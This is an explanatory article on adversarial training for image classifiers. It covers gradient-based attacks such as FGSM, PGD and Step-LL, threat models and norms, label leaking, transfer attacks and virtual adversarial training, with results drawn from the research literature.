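# Adversarial training for image classifiers: the inner attack, ensemble variants and their known weaknesses

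## Adversarial examples and the training objective

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. During training, an attack slightly alters each batch of images so that the classifier tends to mislabel them, and the classifier then learns to give the altered images their correct labels. Researchers began using the method in 2013 and 2014, after finding that changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate neural network mislabel a photograph. The problem matters for any classifier that someone has a reason to deceive. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) mentions the vision systems of autonomous cars, face recognition and malware detection. Generative adversarial networks, which set two networks against each other to produce images, are a different technique with a similar name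 (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*).

### Classifier, loss and gradient

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, written x. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, green and blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 values, which programmers usually rescale from the range 0–255 to 0–1. The classifier is a function with many adjustable weights, together written θ. It computes a probability for each class from x and predicts the class with the highest probability.

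The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on image x when the correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over many labelled images. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights θ, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

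The same calculation also gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which measures how fast the loss would change if each colour value increased. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses this gradient to change the image so that the loss grows. Most of the attacks that matter for adversarial training work this way.

### The first adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave adversarial examples their name. The paper took a correctly classified image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest perturbation r that made the network assign l to x + r while keeping every pixel value within its valid range. Szegedy and colleagues could not solve this problem exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the wrong label, and searched for the weighting at which the label just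 changed to l. This worked for every sample they tried on every network they studied. AlexNet, a network trained on photographs, labelled a set of altered pictures "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such pictures was 0.0065 on the 0–1 scale. If that figure is a root-mean-square change per pixel, as it is in their experiments on digits, it is less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

Random noise does far less harm than adversarial perturbations. On MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, and the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations about one sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. The harm depends on the direction of the change, and harmful directions are rare enough that random sampling seldom finds one.

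They also found that adversarial examples computed for one network often fooled another with a different architecture, or one trained on a different half of the data. The rates ranged from 2% to 87% between pairs of models. Digits altered to fool a network with 200 units in each hidden layer caused a 20.3% error rate in a network with 100 per layer, while somewhat larger random noise caused no errors in it. This property, called transferability, means that an attacker can fool a network without seeing it.

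A second group came to the subject from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) that told the digit 3 from the digit 7. Their attack took a small gradient step, projected the image back to the edge of the permitted region if it had moved further from the original than a preset distance, and repeated. Most adversarial training now relies on an attack with the same outline. They also attacked a more practical target, software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, and between five and ten additions almost always got a malicious file past a linear classifier.

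The best-known picture of an adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It shows a panda that a network labelled correctly, beside a nearly identical copy that the network labelled a gibbon with high confidence. They made the copy with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of fixed size along the sign of the loss gradient with respect to the image.

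### Threat models, norms and budgets

A claim that a classifier is robust means little until someone states what it is robust against. The statement is the threat model, and Biggio and colleagues divided it into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. For images the goal is usually any wrong label, though some attacks aim for a particular one. Capability is a limit on the perturbation δ, the difference between the altered image and the original, and the field measures δ in one of three norms:

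- The L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single colour value.
- The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²), is the straight-line distance between the two images.
- The L1 norm, ‖δ‖₁ = Σᵢ |δᵢ|, is the sum of all the changes.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm that the threat model allows. An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every value at once, each by at most ε. An L2 budget lets the attacker make a few large changes or many small ones. On a 32-by-32 colour image with an L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can change one value by half its range or all 3,072 values by about 0.009 each. Biggio and colleagues used the L1 norm for their digits, limiting the total change to 5,000 grey levels across 784 pixels.

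Two datasets and two budgets recur throughout the literature. CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Its customary L-infinity budget is 8/255, which lets each colour value move by up to eight of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. The classification version of ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks commonly take them as crops of 224 by 224 pixels. The customary budget there is 4/255, half as much per value, but each crop has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. The attacker can therefore move an image up to 6.1 in straight-line distance on ImageNet, compared with 1.7 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracies are not comparable between the two datasets, or between different budgets on the same dataset.

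These norms are a convenient substitute for the attacker's real constraint, which is that the picture should still look like the same thing to a person. Nobody has a formula for that. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking unchanged but may alter many pixel values by much more than 8/255. Mądry and colleagues adopted the L-infinity budget as a stand-in for visual similarity and called for more comprehensive notions of it. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) state in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that L-infinity robustness is not an end goal for secure machine learning.

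The last part of the threat model is what the attacker knows about the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights and can compute its gradients. The US standards body NIST (2025), in its classification of attacks on machine learning, extends the term to full knowledge of the system, including the training data, in order to test against the worst case. An adaptive attack, which is designed around a particular defence, is a white-box attack in this sense. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on another model and hopes that it also works on the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends images to the target and uses the labels or confidence scores it returns, as any customer of a cloud service could.

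Authors often use "black-box" for both of the last two, which causes confusion because a defence may stop only one of them. An attacker can also combine the two. Biggio and colleagues sent 100 sample files to their PDF detector, trained a substitute on its outputs, and attacked the substitute. The resulting files evaded the real detector only slightly less often than files made with full knowledge of it.

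### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on images as they come. Mądry and colleagues wrote down what a robust classifier should minimise instead, borrowing a form that robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics, had used since the work of Abraham Wald:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over images and their labels. The formula's inner problem is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for fixed weights. The outer problem is training, which chooses weights that make this worst loss small on average. If the average worst loss came close to zero, almost no allowed perturbation could cause an error, whatever method an attacker used to look for one.

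Because the maximum sits inside the minimum, the attacker moves second and already knows the weights. Mądry and Kolter, in *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of their tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, stress that the objective therefore assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier. A defence that relies on secret weights does not meet this objective.

Training on this objective requires the gradient of a maximum, which looks awkward. A result known as Danskin's theorem supplies it: find the perturbation that attains the maximum, then take the ordinary gradient of the loss at that point. Adversarial training follows directly from this. For each batch of images, it

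1. runs an attack (the inner attack) on every image with the current weights held fixed;
2. computes the loss on the altered images with their correct labels;
3. updates the weights to lower that loss, and goes on to the next batch.

Many versions, including the earliest, also count the unaltered images in the loss. The theorem strictly holds only when step 1 finds the true maximum. Mądry and Kolter report that in practice the procedure works better the closer the attack comes to that maximum, so a strong inner attack is key.

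Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a named attack and budget. In a small demonstration on MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, Mądry and Kolter trained the same network with ordinary and adversarial training, then attacked it with 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes many small gradient steps and keeps the total change to the image within the budget. The ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 98.9% and a robust accuracy of 29%. The network trained with PGD as the inner attack had a clean accuracy of 99.2% and a robust accuracy of 97.2%. They warn that the small gain in clean accuracy is specific to MNIST.

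### Why an attack gives only a bound

No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network of useful size. The loss has many local maxima as a function of the perturbation, and a gradient search that reaches one of them cannot determine whether a higher one exists elsewhere in the budget. Exhaustive search is infeasible because a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3,072 possible perturbations even if each value can only move to one end or the other of its allowed range.

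Exact methods turn the network into an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, with one variable for each hidden unit. Such problems are NP-complete, so no known algorithm keeps the running time manageable in all cases as the network grows. According to *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2021), exact verification takes hours even for small networks, and adversarial training would need a solution for every image on every pass through the data.

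An attack gives a lower bound on the worst loss. The perturbation it returns lies within the budget, so the loss there is at most the true maximum, and perhaps much less. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Each image that an attack turns into an error proves that the classifier is not robust there, but an image that survives may still have a nearby adversarial example that the attack missed. Suppose an attack causes errors on 4,000 of 10,000 test images. The true robust accuracy is then at most 60%. If a second attack causes errors on 500 of the remaining 6,000, the bound drops to 55%, and later attacks can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

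The looseness of the bound depends on the classifier as well as the attack. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, the choice of attack made little difference. Error was 2.6% under FGSM, 2.8% under the 20-step attack and 2.9% when Mądry and Kolter doubled the steps. The choice mattered more in the PDF experiments, where neural networks at first looked much more robust than support vector machines. Biggio and colleagues traced this to regions where the network's output was almost flat, so the gradient was near zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files, it found evasions that the plain gradient had missed, which showed that the networks had been vulnerable from the start.

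Certified defences instead compute a provable upper bound on the worst loss. This bound gives a guaranteed, though often pessimistic, minimum for robust accuracy.

The looseness of the bound can change during adversarial training. The inner attack uses the gradients of the network being trained, so every weight update also changes how well the next attack works. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the weights influence both the minimisation and the maximisation, and that the training loss can fall for either of two reasons. The worst loss within the budget may have shrunk, or the attack may now perform badly because the network's gradients point away from adversarial examples that still exist nearby. The second case is called gradient masking.

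## Training on single-step attacks, 2013–2016

Szegedy and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples in the 2013 paper that named them. They kept a pool of attacked MNIST digits, continually replaced a random part of it with newly made ones, and mixed the pool into the ordinary training set. The network had two hidden layers of 100 units each and ended with an error below 1.2% on unaltered test digits. On the same test, a network of that size reached 1.6% with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. The improvement appeared only when they also attacked the outputs of the hidden layers and trained the layers above on the results. They were trying to make the classifier more accurate, and the paper gives no error rate for this network under attack.

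The L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues was too slow to take much further. In the notation of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), it minimises c·‖r‖₂² + L(θ, x + r, l) for a wrong label l. L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimiser that needs many gradient evaluations, and Szegedy and colleagues ran it again for each value of c. In *DeepFool* (2015), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard timed the attack on a laptop at more than 50 seconds per image for one CIFAR-10 network. At that speed, a single pass through the 50,000 training images would take about 29 days, and training needs many passes with fresh attacks in each. An attack that takes one gradient step needed 0.18 seconds per image on the same network, or two and a half hours per pass. Better hardware would shorten both times, but the L-BFGS attack took over 250 times as long.

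### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions, and the one-step attack came out of this theory. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, and others had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

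A linear classifier computes a score wᵀx + b, where w holds one weight for each input value. A perturbation η changes the score by wᵀη = Σᵢ wᵢηᵢ. If no ηᵢ may exceed ε in size, the largest possible increase comes from moving every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

η = ε · sign(w), which gives wᵀη = ε Σᵢ |wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn

Here n is the number of inputs and m is the mean absolute weight. A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072. If m is 0.01 and the budget is the usual 8/255, the score shifts by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, although no input changes by more than 0.031. In a two-class logistic model, that shift is enough to lower the probability of the correct class from 0.72 to 0.50.

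If every weight has magnitude 0.01, random-sign noise of the same size typically shifts the score by about 0.017, some 55 times less than the worst-case shift, because most of the terms cancel. For a fixed ε, the worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs. With the same mean weight magnitude and half the ε, a 224-by-224 colour photograph would give a worst-case shift of 23.6, though a model trained on images of that size would probably have smaller weights.

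Deep networks are non-linear, but many of their parts are nearly linear because such parts make training easier. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one MNIST digit steadily along a fixed adversarial direction and plotted the network's ten class scores, which followed nearly straight segments. The wrong label held over a wide range of step sizes, which does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets. Under this linear theory, attacks transfer between networks because networks trained on similar data learn similar weights, so the same direction harms them all. When a linear classifier and a deep network both mislabelled an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which is strongly non-linear, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the theory did not explain every mistake that transferred.

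### The fast gradient sign method

If a network is roughly linear near an image, its loss there is roughly

L(θ, x + η, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ηᵀ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)

The gradient now plays the part of w, so the same argument gives the perturbation with the highest approximate loss:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs one gradient calculation and uses only the sign of the gradient, so a colour value that hardly affects the loss changes as much as one that affects it strongly. Implementations then clip the image to the valid range of colour values.

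On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM caused a linear classifier to mislabel 99.9% of test digits. A maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, mislabelled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. This ε is large, allowing each pixel to change by about 64 of the 255 brightness steps, but MNIST pixels are almost all black or white and people can still read the altered digits.

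FGSM is only as good as the linear approximation it uses. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it needed perturbations about five times as large in the L2 norm as those of their own iterative attack, DeepFool. Comparing the attacks in that norm puts FGSM at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it was derived for the L-infinity norm and changes every pixel by design. However, the choice of norm does not explain their other finding, that some images in some datasets still did not fool the network however large they made ε.

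### Logistic regression and the L1 penalty

For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the exact worst case and adversarial training has a closed form. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the model's probability for +1 be 1/(1 + exp(−(wᵀx + b))). The quantity y(wᵀx + b) is the margin, which is positive when the model is right and large when it is right with confidence. The ordinary loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)). An attacker with budget ε can reduce the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training minimises

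E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(wᵀx + b))) ]

Goodfellow and colleagues write the formula with y multiplying the whole bracket, which is correct only for y = +1. The form above is correct for both labels.

The result resembles an L1 penalty, a common way to discourage large weights, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the ordinary loss. Adversarial training instead puts the term inside the logarithm. In the CIFAR-10 example, ε‖w‖₁ is 0.96. The attack raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.29 for an image exactly on the decision boundary, and from 0.002 to 0.006 for an image with a margin of 6. An L1 penalty with λ = ε adds 0.96 in both cases. Adversarial training therefore stops pushing the weights down once the model classifies its training images with a wide margin, while an L1 penalty continues to push them down. If the model cannot fit the data well, the margins stay small and adversarial training makes the fit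 worse.

The L1 penalty overestimates the damage from a perturbation even more when the network has more classes or layers, because it is calculated as if one perturbation could do the worst possible damage to every output at once. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks successfully with FGSM at ε = 0.25, but an L1 coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network with more than 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but did not improve accuracy.

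The gap is narrower for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) compares L-infinity adversarial training with Lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. It finds that the two produce almost the same sequence of models as the attack or penalty gets stronger, and that both set many weights to zero. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) therefore treats adversarial training as a practical alternative to Lasso and develops faster solvers for it.

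### The mixed loss and the MNIST results

For deep networks there is no closed form, so Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a weighted average of the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM version:

α L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" averaged the losses on clean and adversarial images (α = 0.5) and did not tune α. Its attack used the sign of the gradient. The sign function is flat almost everywhere, so the weight update doesn't account for how the attack will change in response. The paper also tried attacks without this property, such as adding a scaled gradient to the image, but training on those improved accuracy much less.

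Adversarial training lowered the maxout network's error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. The network was then enlarged from 240 units per layer to 1,600, and the error on attacked validation digits determined when to stop training. The enlarged network's error averaged 0.782% over five runs with adversarial training, compared with 1.14% without it. The best earlier result on this version of MNIST was 0.79%, so the improvement over previous work was small enough to be due to chance.

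The effect on robustness was much larger. Under FGSM with ε = 0.25, the error fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the trained network's average confidence when it made a mistake was still 81.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained two networks with random noise of the same size, and FGSM still caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as with no defence. Random noise has no preferred direction, so its dot product with the weights is zero on average, and it seldom produces difficult examples for the network to learn from.

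The 17.9% error rate is for the attack used in training. A stronger attack could only have raised it, and the paper does not report results for one.

### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, took the method from small images to ImageNet, and this time they tested the result with stronger attacks. They trained Inception v3, a convolutional network from Google, on 50 machines for about 150,000 steps. Each machine processed 32 images at a time and replaced 16 of them with attacked versions. With m images in a batch, k of them attacked, the loss was

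[ Σ over clean images of L + λ Σ over attacked images of L ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" attacked half of each 32-image batch and weighted the loss on those images by λ = 0.3, so they carried about 23% of the total weight. Attacking all 32 images instead reduced clean accuracy from 77.6% to 76.3% and hardly changed robustness. Training with a fixed perturbation size ε gave robustness only at that size, so the paper used a new random ε for each image, between 0 and 16 brightness steps out of 255, with small values more likely.

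For the inner attack they preferred a variant of FGSM, the single-step least-likely-class method or Step-LL. It finds the class y_LL to which the network gives the lowest probability and takes one step towards it:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

The minus sign is there because the attack lowers the loss for the target class. The idea of targeting the least likely class came from their earlier paper *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). ImageNet has many similar classes, so an attack that only raises the loss for the correct class may just make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. The least likely class is usually very different from the correct one, so the attack has to cause a larger error, such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane.

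The earlier paper also introduced two multi-step attacks that serve as the harder test. The basic iterative method repeats FGSM in steps of one brightness level and clips the image after every step to keep it within ε of the original. The iterative least-likely-class method does the same with Step-LL. Both take 20 steps at ε = 16. The table gives the share of 50,000 validation images that the networks classified correctly.

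| Training | Test attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Step-LL | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| With Step-LL | Step-LL | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Ordinary | Iterative least-likely | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| With Step-LL | Iterative least-likely | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary | Basic iterative | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
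| With Step-LL | Basic iterative | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

Kurakin and colleagues reported that training on one-step attacks gave no robustness to iterative ones. At ε = 4, now the customary ImageNet budget, their adversarially trained network had 74.0% accuracy under the one-step attack Step-LL, less than four points below its clean accuracy, but 7.5% under the iterative least-likely-class attack. Against the basic iterative method, it did slightly worse than a network with no adversarial training.

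They also tried training on the iterative attacks. This took a lot of computation, considerably lowered accuracy on clean images and did not make the networks robust. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. Researchers have since returned to single-step training, with changes that guard against its earlier failure. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks.

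Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points on ImageNet, although it had raised clean accuracy on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that it acts as a regulariser, a constraint that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. This helps when labelled data are scarce and overfitting is the main problem. Networks trained on ImageNet at the time still made many errors on their own training images, so a further constraint could reduce accuracy more than it helped.

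### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM instead of Step-LL for both training and testing, the network was more accurate on attacked images (86.2% to 88.7%, depending on ε) than on clean ones (76.6%). Attacks are designed to cause errors, so this result means something is wrong with the measurement.

Label leaking occurs when a network trained on FGSM images learns to recover the correct label from the pattern that the attack adds. FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label, so the pattern depends on that label, and a single simple operation produces it, so the network can learn to recognise it. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label, as with Step-LL. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is more varied and harder to predict.

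Kurakin and colleagues retested the MNIST network from 2014 and found that it leaked labels too. At ε = 0.3, it classified 79 of the 10,000 test digits correctly only when the attack had used their true labels. Nobody had noticed the leaking because the attack caused far more errors than that.

Their explanation rested on when the effect appeared and when it vanished. He, Li and colleagues (2023) later came close to testing it directly in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM until it had 99.3% accuracy under FGSM, 75.9% on clean images and 0.1% under PGD. They then gave FGSM random labels instead of the correct ones and measured how often the network predicted those random labels. Chance would give 10%, but the rate reached about 40% for a network trained at ε = 8/255 and more than 90% for one trained at 16/255.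 At the larger ε, the predictions depended mainly on the perturbation and hardly at all on the image. Removing one channel from the first layer of the original network cut its accuracy under FGSM from 99.3% to 13.0% but barely changed its clean accuracy.

Kurakin and colleagues recommended against measuring robustness with FGSM or any other one-step attack that uses the correct label. They suggested using the label the network predicts instead. The resulting attack works for testing but was a poor inner attack for training. At ε = 4, a network trained with it had 42.0% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 39.0% for an undefended network and 75.1% for one trained with Step-LL.

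### What the 2016 experiment implied about transfer attacks

A network that fails against iterative attacks may still be useful if attackers cannot run those attacks. The weights of many deployed classifiers are secret, so an attacker may have to rely on transfer attacks. Kurakin and colleagues measured how often such attacks work between four networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, a third with a different activation function, and the newer Inception v4. They took images that fooled the source network at ε = 16 and counted how many also fooled the target.

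FGSM images transferred 47% to 59% of the time, compared with 30% to 46% for images from the basic iterative method and only 9% to 15% for images from the iterative least-likely-class method. The least-likely-class method was by far the strongest attack on the network it was computed for, fooling it on more than 99% of images. Kurakin and colleagues thought that iterative attacks might overfit to the weights of one network.

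An attacker without the network's weights seemed to have no good option. Adversarial training appeared to stop single-step attacks, which transferred well, and the iterative attacks that still broke the trained network seldom transferred. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that adversarial training gave "indirect robustness" against black-box attacks.

The conclusion was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, but Tramèr and colleagues refuted it in 2017. A network's own gradients ought to be the best guide to its weaknesses, so if a single-step attack with full access to the weights did little damage, the same attack computed on a different network should have done even less. But all four networks in the transfer experiment had ordinary training, and the paper reports no test of attacks transferred to an adversarially trained one. There was a small sign of the problem in the 2014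 MNIST results, where attacks computed on the undefended maxout network caused a 19.6% error rate in the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% from attacks computed on the adversarially trained network itself. Tramèr and colleagues found a larger gap in the adversarially trained ImageNet network, which had 36.3% error on Step-LL images computed on an ordinary network and 26.6% on images computed on itself.

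## Virtual adversarial training, 2015–2019

When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their MNIST network on attacked digits in 2014, its error on clean digits also fell slightly. The following year, a group based mainly at Kyoto University introduced virtual adversarial training (VAT) to pursue this gain in accuracy on ordinary images. VAT attacks each image without using the correct label, so it can also learn from unlabelled images. In 2019, two methods used the group's loss function for defence instead.

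### The network's prediction in place of the label

Ordinary adversarial training searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss for the correct label. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, searched instead for the perturbation that most changes the network's current prediction, whether or not that prediction is right. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of class probabilities p and q:

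KL(p‖q) = Σᵧ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. If a two-class prediction moves from p = (0.9, 0.1) to q = (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is 0.9 log 1.5 + 0.1 log 0.25, or about 0.23. Swapping p and q gives 0.31, so the order matters.

Let p(·|x, θ) be the probabilities that a network with weights θ assigns to the classes for image x. The inner attack looks for the perturbation r that maximises

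D(r) = KL( p(·|x, θ) ‖ p(·|x + r, θ) ), subject to ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε

The maximising r is the virtual adversarial perturbation. The 2015 paper defines the local distributional smoothness of the network at x as −D(r) for this r, so a value near zero means that no small perturbation changes the prediction much. Training then minimises

(ordinary loss on the labelled images) + α · (average of the largest D over labelled and unlabelled images)

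The method is called "virtual" because the classifier's prediction stands in for a label. That prediction may be wrong, especially early in training, and the penalty then helps preserve the wrong answer until the labelled images correct it. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this correction with points in a plane, 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled. After ten updates, the boundary between the two predicted classes still ran through the data, and the penalty was high for points near it. Further training moved the boundary into the gap between the clusters, so that unlabelled points took the label of the labelled points in their cluster.

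### Finding the perturbation

FGSM cannot solve this inner problem. D is never negative and equals zero at r = 0, so r = 0 is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. A one-step attack from the clean image would have no direction to follow. Miyato and colleagues therefore used the next term in the Taylor expansion:

D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of D at r = 0, and describes how sharply D curves upwards in each direction. Multiplying an eigenvector of H by H only scales it, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Among perturbations of length ε, ½ rᵀHr is largest along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, where it equals ½ε²λ₁. For small ε, VAT therefore penalizes the network's sharpest curvature by ½αε²λ₁, so doubling ε has the same effect as quadrupling α. Miyato and colleagues fixed α at 1 in their benchmark experiments and tuned only ε.

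For a CIFAR-10 image, H has 3,072 rows and columns. The number of operations needed to compute its eigenvectors grows with the cube of that size and is roughly 29 billion per image. Power iteration needs much less computation. It starts from a random direction d of length 1 and repeatedly replaces d with Hd, rescaled to length 1. Each multiplication stretches the part of d along the leading eigenvector more than the other parts, so d turns towards that eigenvector unless it started exactly perpendicular to it.

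For a Hessian H with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the curvature along the starting direction d = (1, 1)/√2 is dᵀHd = (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. Multiplying d by H and rescaling gives (4, 1)/√17, along which the curvature is (4 · 16 + 1)/17 ≈ 3.82. One iteration therefore brings the curvature close to its maximum of 4, and a second would raise it to about 3.99. Convergence is slower when the two largest eigenvalues are closer together.

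Power iteration needs only the product Hd, which Miyato and colleagues obtained without ever building H. The product is approximately the change in the gradient of D between r = 0 and a nearby point r = ξd, divided by the small number ξ. The gradient at r = 0 is zero, so one gradient calculation at ξd is enough. The 2017 experiments used ξ = 10⁻⁶ and a single power iteration. For each image, the whole procedure

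1. draws a random direction d of length 1;
2. computes the gradient g of D at r = ξd;
3. sets r = εg/‖g‖₂;
4. updates the weights to lower D(r), treating r and the clean prediction as constants.

Both constants in step 4 matter. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues found the derivative of r with respect to the weights so erratic that including it spoiled the regularisation, and fixing the clean prediction improved accuracy further. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, describe a worse failure in a defence with the same loss. When the target prediction was not held constant, the network learned to give every class the same probability on unlabelled images. The penalty was then zero, but accuracy on clean test images was close to chance.

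With a single power iteration, VAT takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training. More iterations did not reduce the error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, which was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. Miyato and colleagues inferred that the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the second in their networks, but warned that this might not hold for other data or models.

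For logistic regression, the VAT penalty for an image is approximately ½p(1 − p)ε²‖w‖₂², where p is the probability the model assigns to one of its two classes. The L2 norm of the weights appears because the attack has an L2 budget, just as the L-infinity attack in FGSM training produced the L1 norm. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an image on the decision boundary and about 0.0025 for one with a margin of 6, so the penalty nearly disappears once the model is confident, as it does in FGSM training.

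### Results with few labels

In the 2015 experiments on MNIST, a network with ordinary training on 100 labelled digits had a test error of 21.98%. VAT with the same 100 labels and 58,900 unlabelled digits reduced this to 2.33%. With 3,000 labels, the error fell from 4.32% to 1.25%. These results also relied on a validation set of 1,000 further labelled digits, which was used to choose ε. The best competing method, the ladder network, had 1.06% error with 100 labels.

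The 2017 paper added convolutional networks and a control that replaces the virtual adversarial perturbation with a random one and changes nothing else. SVHN is a dataset of house-number digits photographed from the street. The table gives test errors without data augmentation.

| Method | MNIST, 100 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random perturbations | 6.81% | 8.41% | 18.56% |
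| VAT, same network | 1.36% | 6.83% | 14.87% |
| VAT, larger network | – | 5.77% | 14.18% |
| VAT with entropy term, larger network | – | 4.28% | 13.15% |
| Best earlier method in the comparison | 0.93% | 5.43% | 16.55% |

The entropy term encourages confident predictions. VAT had the lowest error on CIFAR-10 even without this term, but on SVHN only with it. Adding shifted and mirrored copies of the images lowered the best errors to 3.86% on SVHN and 10.55% on CIFAR-10. VAT also reduced error when every training image had a label, but by less. On CIFAR-10 with 50,000 labels, the error was 6.67% for the baseline, 6.30% with random perturbations and 5.81% with VAT.

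The advantage over random perturbations follows from the Hessian's eigenvalues. A random perturbation of length ε produces an average D of ½ε² times the mean eigenvalue, while the worst perturbation of that length produces ½ε² times the largest. If one eigenvalue dominated all the others on a CIFAR-10 image, the mean would be about 1/3,072 of the maximum. A larger ε can compensate, but it also pushes the network to be smooth in thousands of directions where the network was already smooth.

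Random perturbations also make the training gradient noisier, which alone could have explained their higher error. To check this on MNIST, Miyato and colleagues averaged the gradients from nine random perturbations at each update, which reduced the noise at the start of training to about the level of VAT. They also used the best α for the random method, but VAT with α = 1 still had the lower error.

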